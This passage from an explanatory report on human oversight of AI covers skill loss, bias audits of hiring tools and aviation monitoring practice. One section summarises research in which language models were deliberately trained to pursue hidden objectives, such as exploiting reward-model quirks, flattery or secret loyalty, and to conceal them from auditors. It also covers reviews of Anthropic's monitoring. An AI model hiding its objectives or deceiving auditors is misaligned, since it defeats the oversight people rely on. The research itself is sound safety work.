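People in the first three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. People who left the checking to the AI scored lowest. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Effort alone did not seem to help, since people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

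The experiment lasted about an hour, and no participant's job depended on knowing Trio. However, experiments with school problems had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people who unexpectedly lost their AI assistant solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. Those who lost the assistant also gave up more often, so some of the gap may reflect persistence rather than knowledge.

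### From doing a task worse to checking it worse

These studies measured how well people work without AI, not how well they catch its errors. The debugging questions come closest, but a quiz question tells people that there is an error to find. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that sustained use of AI weakens the abilities needed for oversight, including noticing abnormalities. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and infers from a decline in their confidence that they became less able to verify AI answers. In the gym experiment, though, programmers were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had repaired it.

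People who check an output against their own judgment should get worse at checking as they lose skill. In the earlier example, software that was right about 95% of scans was wrong in half of its disagreements with an equally accurate radiologist. If the radiologist's accuracy falls to 90%, the software will be wrong in only about a third of their disagreements. The radiologist then has good reason to defer more often, and will let more of the software's errors through.

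Losing skill at a task has less effect on the ability to check it when checking draws on different knowledge. Someone could forget how to write Python and still notice that a timetable had merged two gym classes. But Shen and Tamkin's results are a reason not to rely on this too much. The AI group fell behind least in reading code and most in finding errors in it, so people may be able to follow a program without noticing what is wrong with it.

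*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* concludes that no existing evidence isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect errors without AI. It proposes linking records of people's work to repeated tests of how well they detect errors.

### Whether checkers need the practice

People might also learn to check well by practicing checking, without doing the underlying work. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that judgment develops through the checks that using an assistant requires. The theory covers cases where people receive correct feedback after each answer, and explicitly excludes everyday work in which an assistant's errors go unnoticed.

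The gym experiment offers some support, since participants caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. But they already knew how to program, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could learn to check code without ever writing any. Bainbridge also thought that useful knowledge requires feedback. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether ordinary checking provides enough feedback, and people who approve a faulty output often never learn that it was faulty.

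Others might reply that the lost skill no longer matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts that delegation can be harmless when the AI is reliable and people seldom need the skill for anything important. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search. A hospital that always has the software running might similarly care only about how many adenomas the doctor and the software find together.

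This reply is less convincing for checkers, because their skill matters precisely when the AI is wrong. It would hold for a task where people no longer catch errors that the AI and other automatic checks miss, but then there would be little reason to employ a checker.

### Ways to preserve the skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Some regulators now require regular practice, such as take-offs and landings for pilots. To keep an active licence, American nuclear reactor operators have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. They also take an operating test every year.

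The equivalent for AI would be scheduled work without it. Doctors at the Polish centres already worked without AI in almost half of the later colonoscopies, but detection without AI still fell. The Japanese centre had AI in only half of its examination units, and detection without AI did not fall. Neither study compared these doctors with others who used AI all the time, so neither can show whether the work without AI protected their skills.

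Researchers have tested other ways of keeping people involved. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was low, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. A small cost might therefore protect learning, although people who ask for help may also differ in other ways from those who don't. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which feedback about people's own thinking made them hand less work to an AI assistant. These experiments tested learning or reliance on AI, so it is uncertain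 whether the same methods would help people catch more errors.

Organisations can't safely wait for a failure before they start retraining people. Suppose a team loses 10% of its ability each year and new training takes four years to have an effect. To stay at the required level through the third year, the team has to start about 37% above it (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

A hospital could test whether regular practice without AI helps doctors catch its errors by randomly assigning some doctors to work without it one day a week. At the start and a year later, the hospital would measure how many planted errors every doctor catches and how often they flag correct output as wrong. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it, so the hospital should probably use a separate set of test cases instead of planting many errors in the doctors' daily work.

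## What auditors need to know and to see

Auditors can choose their cases, while overseers judge whatever cases come up while they are on duty. An auditor who suspects that a hiring tool marks down Turkish names can take 500 applications, submit each one twice with only the name changed, and count how often the decision changes. A recruiter who uses the tool every day may never see two applications that differ only in the name.

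Auditors can also examine thousands of decisions together, which they must do to find unfair patterns. But they usually know the system less well than its users do, and they arrive too late to stop a harmful output. They also need access to the system. If the company won't let them submit applications, even skilled auditors can't run the test with changed names.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a criterion for failure. For the hiring tool, this could be unequal acceptance rates or unequal error rates, and the auditor has to say which before looking at the results. Choosing well requires knowledge of employment law and of the job. A statistician can measure either inequality but has no special authority to decide which one matters.

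Next, the auditor selects cases, which requires statistics. If a fault affects a share p of all cases, the chance that n random cases include at least one example is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of cases, an auditor needs a random sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. Suppose a hiring tool treats only people returning from parental leave unfairly, and they make up 2% of applicants. A sample of 299 would contain about six of them, too few to show a pattern. The auditor should deliberately select more people from that group, but only someone who knows about recruitment is likely to think of it.

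Testing mostly takes machine-learning expertise. Suppose the tool makes the same decision on 445 of the 500 applications with either name, accepts 42 only with the German name and 13 only with the Turkish one. If it favoured neither group, the 55 changed decisions should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand audits. An auditor who understands how models learn would also know what this test can miss. For example, the tool might mark down applicants who went to school in Turkey, and changing their names would not reveal that.

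The auditor then has to work out what the result means. A recruiter may know of a legitimate reason for a difference, such as a language requirement, and an engineer may recognise a fault in the training data. Finally, the auditor writes a report, which should state both what they found and what they could not test. This step requires independence more than technical skill, because the company that pays for the audit may prefer a shorter list of problems.

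### What an impact ratio misses

The commonest measure in audits of hiring tools is the impact ratio. It is the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The tool therefore fails, and would have to select at least 24% of women to pass.

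The ratio does not depend on how many people applied. If there were 50 men and 50 women, the tool selected 15 men and 10 women, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 of each, the ratio would still be 0.67, but a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

It also takes no account of who was qualified. The tool in this table has a perfect ratio of 1:

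| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 270 | 180 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 30 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 32.5% | 55% |

The tool is much more likely to reject a qualified woman than a qualified man, but it selects women and men at equal rates overall because it also selects more unqualified women. To discover this, an auditor needs to know which applicants were qualified. Employers rarely learn this about the people they reject, so someone who knows the job would have to reassess a sample of the applications.

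Tools that reject few people can pass too easily. If a tool accepts 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.91, which passes comfortably, although the tool rejects women ten times as often. Combining data from different employers can also hide a problem. Suppose one employer has 1,000 applicants of each sex and selects 30% of both, while another has 200 of each and selects 30% of the men but only 15% of the women. The second employer's ratio is 0.5, but an auditor who combined the two would calculate 0.92.

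The ratio is still useful. Anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate it without access to the model, and a value like 0.67 in a large sample is a good reason to investigate. But most of an auditor's expertise lies in knowing what else to check.

### New York's hiring law

According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people for jobs in New York City must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios each year. They must publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law took effect in July 2023 and was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. The audits cover only race and gender, so they would not reveal that a tool marked down older or disabled applicants.

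The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

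The gap seems to come mainly from how the department conducted its reviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state's criticisms, which included inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. The department had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or had posted no bias audit, because the reviewer had to notice that something was missing.

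The comparison doesn't show that the state's auditors knew more about machine learning. Their job was to find what the department had overlooked, so they had reason to be suspicious, and they may have spent longer on each company. Some of the 17 cases could also be false alarms, since they were only potential violations.

An outsider often can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out, so an employer whose managers mainly make the decision doesn't have to publish an audit. In a search described in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, they found audit reports for 14 and notices to applicants for 12. Some of the others must have been breaking the law, but the students couldn't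 tell which ones used a tool, or how.

Most published audits showed ratios above the four-fifths threshold. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad ratio has a strong incentive to decide that its managers, rather than the tool, play the predominant role in hiring, and so publish nothing. An auditor who can demand internal records could check that decision, but someone who has only the employer's website could not, even with more knowledge of statistics.

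In 2026 the city ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors of hiring tools at least know what kind of failure they are looking for. A developer of language models may want to find out whether a model has learned to pursue an unintended aim, without knowing what that aim might be.

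In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The language model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as recipes that contain chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit its objective.

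Four teams of researchers who knew nothing about the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three teams had the model's internal parameters and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

The successful teams tried to provoke strange behaviour, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, some of which people can interpret. For example, one pattern might be active mainly when the text is about reward models. A team could then search for that term in the training data, which contained the invented documents.

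The result suggests that access mattered a lot, but only one team lacked it. All the participants were AI researchers, so the game also can't show how well a lawyer or an ordinary software tester would have done. In later work on the same model, Marks and colleagues found a method that might have helped the fourth team. They had the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. These messages could reveal what the model had learned to conceal in its replies. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but an auditor has to think of it.

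*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let it chat with the model, and most included one extra tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

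| Extra tool | Needs access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Has the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Has the model write the user's messages, from many varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Supplies the beginning of the model's replies, for many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Supplies records of conversations from another auditing program | No | 30.9% |
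| Alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to produce a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded no more often with the same three techniques than with plain chat. A technique seems to be of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which prompts to try it on.

In the table, tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best tools that did not. This seems to conflict with the human game, but the successful human teams could search the training data, which none of the agent's tools let it read. The agent may also have been too weak to use the internal tools well, and a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence without improving the agent's results. Sometimes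 the agent hardly used the tool, and at other times it couldn't separate useful evidence from noise or didn't work out what the evidence implied. Programmers in the gym experiment had some of the same difficulties with silent defects.

The agent's results also depended on the type of failure. Records of conversations from the other auditing program lowered its overall success rate, but for models that deferred too readily to users, they raised its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts. For models with a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare, the records lowered its successes from 60 to 37 of 64. Relying on one method can therefore help an auditor find some faults but make others harder to find.

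The agent also succeeded much more often when the researchers had created the behaviour by training the model on documents that described it. With the raw-text tool, it identified more than 80% of those behaviours. The tool helped much less when the models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when the researchers had also used the stronger of two methods to train those models not to confess. A real model that acquired a bad objective by accident would not necessarily have been trained on a description of it, so the high success rates may be too optimistic.

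Success should also have been easier in both experiments than in a real audit, because the agent knew there was something to find and only one of its ten guesses had to be right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiments measured how often the agent found one, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a model without one.

### Auditing a company's own evidence

Some audits examine a developer's arguments about its models instead of testing the models directly. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, has reviewed parts of these reports.

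In one part of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk from its models automating research and development. The evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's sample size, wording and choice of answers, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

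A social scientist would immediately notice faults in a staff survey about a language model, even without knowing how to train one. Suppose 20 people answer the survey and none of them thinks the model could replace a researcher. If they are a random sample, the share of all staff who think so could still plausibly be as high as 14%. If one of the 20 had left that question blank, even the zero would be uncertain.

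Other objections required knowledge of AI research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the danger, long before it could do all of the work. It still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. The reviewers knew enough about other tests to recognize that the conclusion could be right even though the argument for it was weak.

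Access made more difference in the review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers did not test any models for this review and describe it as relatively lightweight, but they read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Anthropic had withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

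Those examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same conclusion for a worse reason. They might have thought that good monitoring kept the risk low, and so expected the risk to stay low for the next, more capable model. That expectation would be unjustified if the risk was low only because the current models had limited abilities. The withheld examples therefore mattered more for predicting future risk than for judging the current models.

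Giving auditors more access can also leave the public less able to check their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and share its main conclusions, but readers can't judge whether the evidence supports those conclusions.

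Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that even the researchers who saw all of it, both its own and Anthropic's, were uncertain how to put it together.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving six people from METR nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It could have blocked publication of the lightweight review, although it did not remove anything.

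SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not an effective check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR's people are too close to those they review. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection is reasonable, but independence is hard to combine with expertise in this field. Few people understand how a leading laboratory trains and monitors its models, and many of them have worked at one or know people who do. Financial auditors face the same problem, but they can draw on a much larger profession.

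### What people without technical training find

A specialist can test only for failures that someone has thought of. People who use a system or are affected by its decisions may think of different ones.

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. They tested this by posting tall images with a white person at one end and a Black person at the other, and checking which face appeared in the preview. Twitter had tested the software before release and found no racial or gender bias. After the complaints, it tested again. *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% difference in favour of women.

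The users found a problem that the company had missed, but their evidence was poor. People mostly share the most striking examples, and no one can tell a 4% difference from a much larger one by looking at a few such pairs of photographs. The users knew what to measure, but measuring it took specialists with a large, balanced set of images.

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to give users some of the specialists' tools. They asked 17 people without technical training to audit a widely used model that flags toxic comments. Finding a pattern in the model's mistakes would normally require labelling thousands of comments, but each participant labelled only a small number, and software predicted how that person would have labelled the rest. The software then showed groups of comments on which the participant and the model probably disagreed, and the participant investigated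 them and wrote a report.

The participants found problems that earlier formal audits had identified and some that had received little attention. For example, the model failed to flag veiled insults that stigmatise a group and wrongly flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. Someone who had never heard a slur used affectionately would be unlikely to include that use in a test for false alarms.

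The participants knew how people in their communities talk, which is domain expertise even though it comes with no qualification. A gym manager's knowledge that back-to-back classes don't overlap is similar. But people disagree about what is toxic, just as clinicians disagree in their judgments, so an auditor would have to decide whose view to use as the standard.

Users can't see patterns that appear only across many decisions, and nobody could have noticed from an ordinary conversation that a model was seeking high scores from reward models. But users might have noticed the odd use of chocolate in its recipes, and an auditor who collected their complaints would have had a useful place to start.

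### Standards and licences for auditors

Auditors of AI systems do not need a general licence. New York's law requires the auditor to be independent, but that is not evidence of competence. A New York State Senate bill defines an "impartial auditor" as someone who exercises objective and impartial judgment, but it specifies no qualifications. A person could meet that definition without knowing that an impact ratio from 50 applicants is unreliable.

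The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets competence requirements for a different kind of audit. It applies to bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Their auditors check whether an organisation has suitable procedures, such as assigning responsibility for risks and monitoring its systems. The certification body must ensure that its audit teams know enough about AI and management systems to do this. An organisation with good procedures could pass even if its model had a hidden objective, because the audit is not meant to search for one.

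*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends formal evaluation of algorithmic auditors, and possibly accreditation. A licence could exclude people who only calculate a ratio and then approve a tool. It could also make auditors more independent, because someone who can lose a licence has a reason to refuse a client who wants a favourable report. Companies currently choose and pay many of their auditors, and a company that dislikes one auditor's standards can look for another.

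The main argument against licensing is that nobody yet knows what the examination should contain. Accountants have agreed rules for what correct accounts look like, but AI auditors have no comparable rules for deciding that a model has no hidden objective. The methods that worked on one set of models in *AuditBench* did little on another. A licence could fix today's methods in place and give companies false reassurance. A rule that only licensed people may test systems could also exclude outsiders, such as the students who searched for New York's missing audits and the users who tested Twitter's cropping.

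Licensing would do less harm if only the people who sign legally required audits needed a license, and everyone else remained free to test systems and publish what they find. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also want audits to involve the people a system is most likely to harm. A licensed auditor could do this by asking them what to test.

An examination for auditors, like one for overseers, could use planted errors and record both the errors candidates find and their false alarms. For hiring tools, the faults might include a bias that disappears when results from several employers are combined. For language models, examiners could adapt the models from *AuditBench*. They would have to keep changing the faults so that candidates could not just learn last year's.

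## Practices from aviation and how far they carry over

Airline pilots have most of what AI auditors lack: a licence, an agreed examination and regular tests with planted faults. They also have decades of experience monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. On a typical flight, the autopilot controls the aircraft most of the way while two pilots program it, monitor it and take over if something goes wrong.

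### Where pilots look

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced airline pilots during an hour in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers, who all flew only the 747-400, made a simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They had to deal with events such as a runway change, and three times the researchers displayed a false label for what the automation was doing.

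These labels matter because an autopilot works in modes. It holds the current altitude in one mode and descends along a planned path in another. Small text on the main display shows the current mode, which can change without any action by the pilot. The pilots in the simulator looked at basic information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. They often didn't confirm modes they had selected themselves, and often didn't notice when the automation changed mode.

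In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a test of 20 pilots. The aircraft was cruising in a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it level at the point where it should begin to descend. To descend, it had to be in VNAV PTH. Only four pilots made sure of this in time. Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing, and the remaining seven apparently never looked at it. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

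The mode label helps only someone who knows what the mode will do next. The researchers tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation after the flight and found gaps. Mumaw blames training courses for new aircraft, which taught pilots how to operate the automation but not why or when to use each mode. Pilots had to learn the rest on the job, with no teacher and little feedback. Someone who sees that a model is 90% accurate, but doesn't know how the agent made the labels, is in much the same position.

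The study had only 20 pilots, so the true share of pilots who would have corrected the mode could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. An experimenter sat in the second pilot's seat, where a real colleague might have caught some of the errors. Even so, the result is a reason not to measure familiarity with a system in hours of use, since these pilots flew no other aircraft and still misunderstood part of that one.

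### Attention divided among tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute complacency to divided attention. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. For example, a pilot talking to air traffic control has good reason to stop watching an instrument that has been right on every previous flight.

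If automation fails once in 1,000 hours and a pilot should spend ten seconds checking it every five minutes, the pilot has to make 12,000 checks, taking 33 hours in all, to catch one fault. Almost every check finds nothing, and the pilot usually has something more urgent to do. From ordinary experience, people mostly learn that the system works. This may be why Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither expertise nor simple practice removes complacency.

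People's minds can wander while their eyes stay on the display. Mumaw and Billman write that performance on tasks that require sustained attention can decline after only 15 minutes. They also cite a study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots seemed able to suppress mind-wandering when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. An employer might therefore get better monitoring from short, scheduled sessions than from whole-day ones.

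### Qualification for one type of aircraft

To fly an airliner, a pilot needs a type rating as well as a licence. A type rating qualifies the pilot to fly one type of aircraft, and getting it involves classes, simulator sessions and a test. Closely related models can share a rating, so a pilot who flies an older version of the Boeing 737 can move to a newer one after a shorter course on the differences.

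A type rating makes system familiarity a formal requirement. Little experimental evidence shows how much it helps, because airlines would not let randomly chosen pilots fly without one. It also relies on the course covering every function that matters and on the aircraft staying the same afterwards.

The Boeing 737 MAX did not meet the first of these conditions. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, and pilots of the previous 737 could qualify for the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

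Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots about MCAS, the function that was pushing the aircraft's nose down, and they could not diagnose it. They had several conflicting warnings, and their training gave them no single cause that would explain both the warnings and the dropping nose. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They had not heard of MCAS either, but they switched off the motors it used to push the nose down and landed safely. People can sometimes stop a fault they do not understand if they have a simple way to switch off the part it affects.

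Knowing about MCAS was not enough to prevent the second accident. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash. In March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX switched off the trim motors, as the published procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand to bring the nose up. They switched the motors back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. When American regulators let the aircraft return to service in 2020, they required simulator training that included MCAS.

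A developer who updates an AI system without describing the change can leave its overseers in the position of the Lion Air Flight 610 crew, who had not been told about MCAS, the flight-control software on their Boeing 737 MAX.

### Simulator tests with failures

Airline pilots regularly return to the simulator after they qualify, typically every six months in Europe. An examiner simulates an engine failure or false instrument readings, and the pilots have to recognise the problem and respond correctly. This lets them practise handling failures that most of them will never meet in a real aircraft.

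Practice on failures helped the students in the spacecraft experiments too, though mainly with the kind of failure they had practised. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found a similar limit among airline pilots, who responded well to emergencies such as a stall when these came up as they did in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots responded less consistently and often less appropriately, so a predictable test partly measures whether people know what is coming.

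Such tests require a list of likely failures, an agreed response to each, and a simulator that behaves like the real aircraft. A flight simulator costs millions, but the equivalent for AI oversight could be cheap, since Ghafouri made faulty runs of a medical agent just by altering correct ones.

### Separate flying and monitoring roles

On each flight, one pilot flies the aircraft, which includes managing the autopilot, and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, and announces deviations and mode changes in standard phrases called callouts. Callouts let each pilot hear whether the other has made a check, much as reading a checklist aloud does for a surgical team.

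In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues tested monitoring by having a captain make deliberate errors in a Boeing 737 simulator. The nineteen first officers monitoring did not know that the captain was working with the researchers. In one challenge, the captain asked for a flap setting at about 190 knots, although the limit for that setting was 170 knots. A good monitoring pilot would point this out and wait before moving the flap lever.

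The researchers analysed eye movements in four of the 15 challenges. Pilots who succeeded seemed to look more at whichever display had the relevant information, and to change their focus more from one challenge to the next, apparently because they knew what question they were trying to answer. This is a reason to doubt that airlines can train monitoring by teaching pilots to look at the instruments in a fixed order.

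Instructors can also be wrong about where pilots look. Pilots tended to look at the main display less when it showed the flight director, a guidance symbol. Several instructors at the airline had expected the symbol to draw more of the monitoring pilot's attention to that display. The sample was small, but it would have been easy to design a course around the instructors' expectation without testing it.

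The study did not compare two pilots with one, and a second person helps less if both look at the same things at the same time. *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) suggests that some accidents attributed to inadequate monitoring may really have resulted from pilots monitoring in parallel. If each pilot looks at the mode label 10% of the time, the label is watched 20% of the time when they take turns, but only 10% when they always look together.

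Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. If roles are separated, the second person therefore needs a different task, enough time to do it, and the standing to contradict the first.

### Flying by hand

Airlines can preserve manual skills by having pilots switch off the autopilot for part of a flight or practise in the simulator, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. An experiment by Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) helps show which skills need this practice. Sixteen airline pilots flew a 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

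Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. This does not prove that mind-wandering weakened the skill, because the researchers did not assign pilots to mind-wander. But it suggests that practice should include the thinking that automation has taken over, as well as the movements. A programmer would get better practice from working out how code should handle a refund than from typing out code that an agent has suggested.

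Manual practice requires a task that a person can do safely from start to finish without the machine. A pilot can land by hand in clear weather, and a radiologist can read a mammogram unaided, but nobody can screen a million card payments a day by hand.

### Confidential incident reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

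The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 partly because of this accident. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for crimes or accidents.

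It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reports are voluntary, they are good evidence that a problem exists but don't reliably show how common it is. Fifty reports of a confusing display could mean that 60 pilots misread it or that 5,000 did.

Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the problem and describing it fully, so a silent failure produces no report. The crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft reported some of their instrument problems to the mechanics but did not mention having to switch off the stabilizer trim motors. The next crew therefore lacked the most useful information about their aircraft.

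### A trained operator in Tempe

Uber's test of self-driving cars in Arizona shows what can happen when a company adopts some of these practices without others. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

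The operator was well prepared by most standards. She had completed a three-week course that included written and driving tests and practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. She had also driven the route 73 times with the software in control. Investigators ruled out her driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

She was watching her phone, however, on which a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. The table reconstructs the last six seconds.

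| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects something ahead but does not recognise a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer away |

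An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react. The software left the decision to the operator. It suppressed hard braking for a second in case the alarm was false, and was designed not to brake in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the collision.

Uber used two people in each car until the autumn of 2017. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. The company then gave both jobs to one operator, with a tablet that made recording easier, so that it could put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of safety and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. A second person might have seen the pedestrian, and would probably have objected to the operator watching a television programme.

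Supervision was weak as well. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year, but because they mostly looked at suspected cases, the number is not a measure of how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash, who had received an award for her performance a few months earlier.

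The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a programme could be both deliberate misconduct and an effect of complacency, since 73 uneventful trips would make breaking the rule seem much safer. More training on the system would have been a poor remedy for either.

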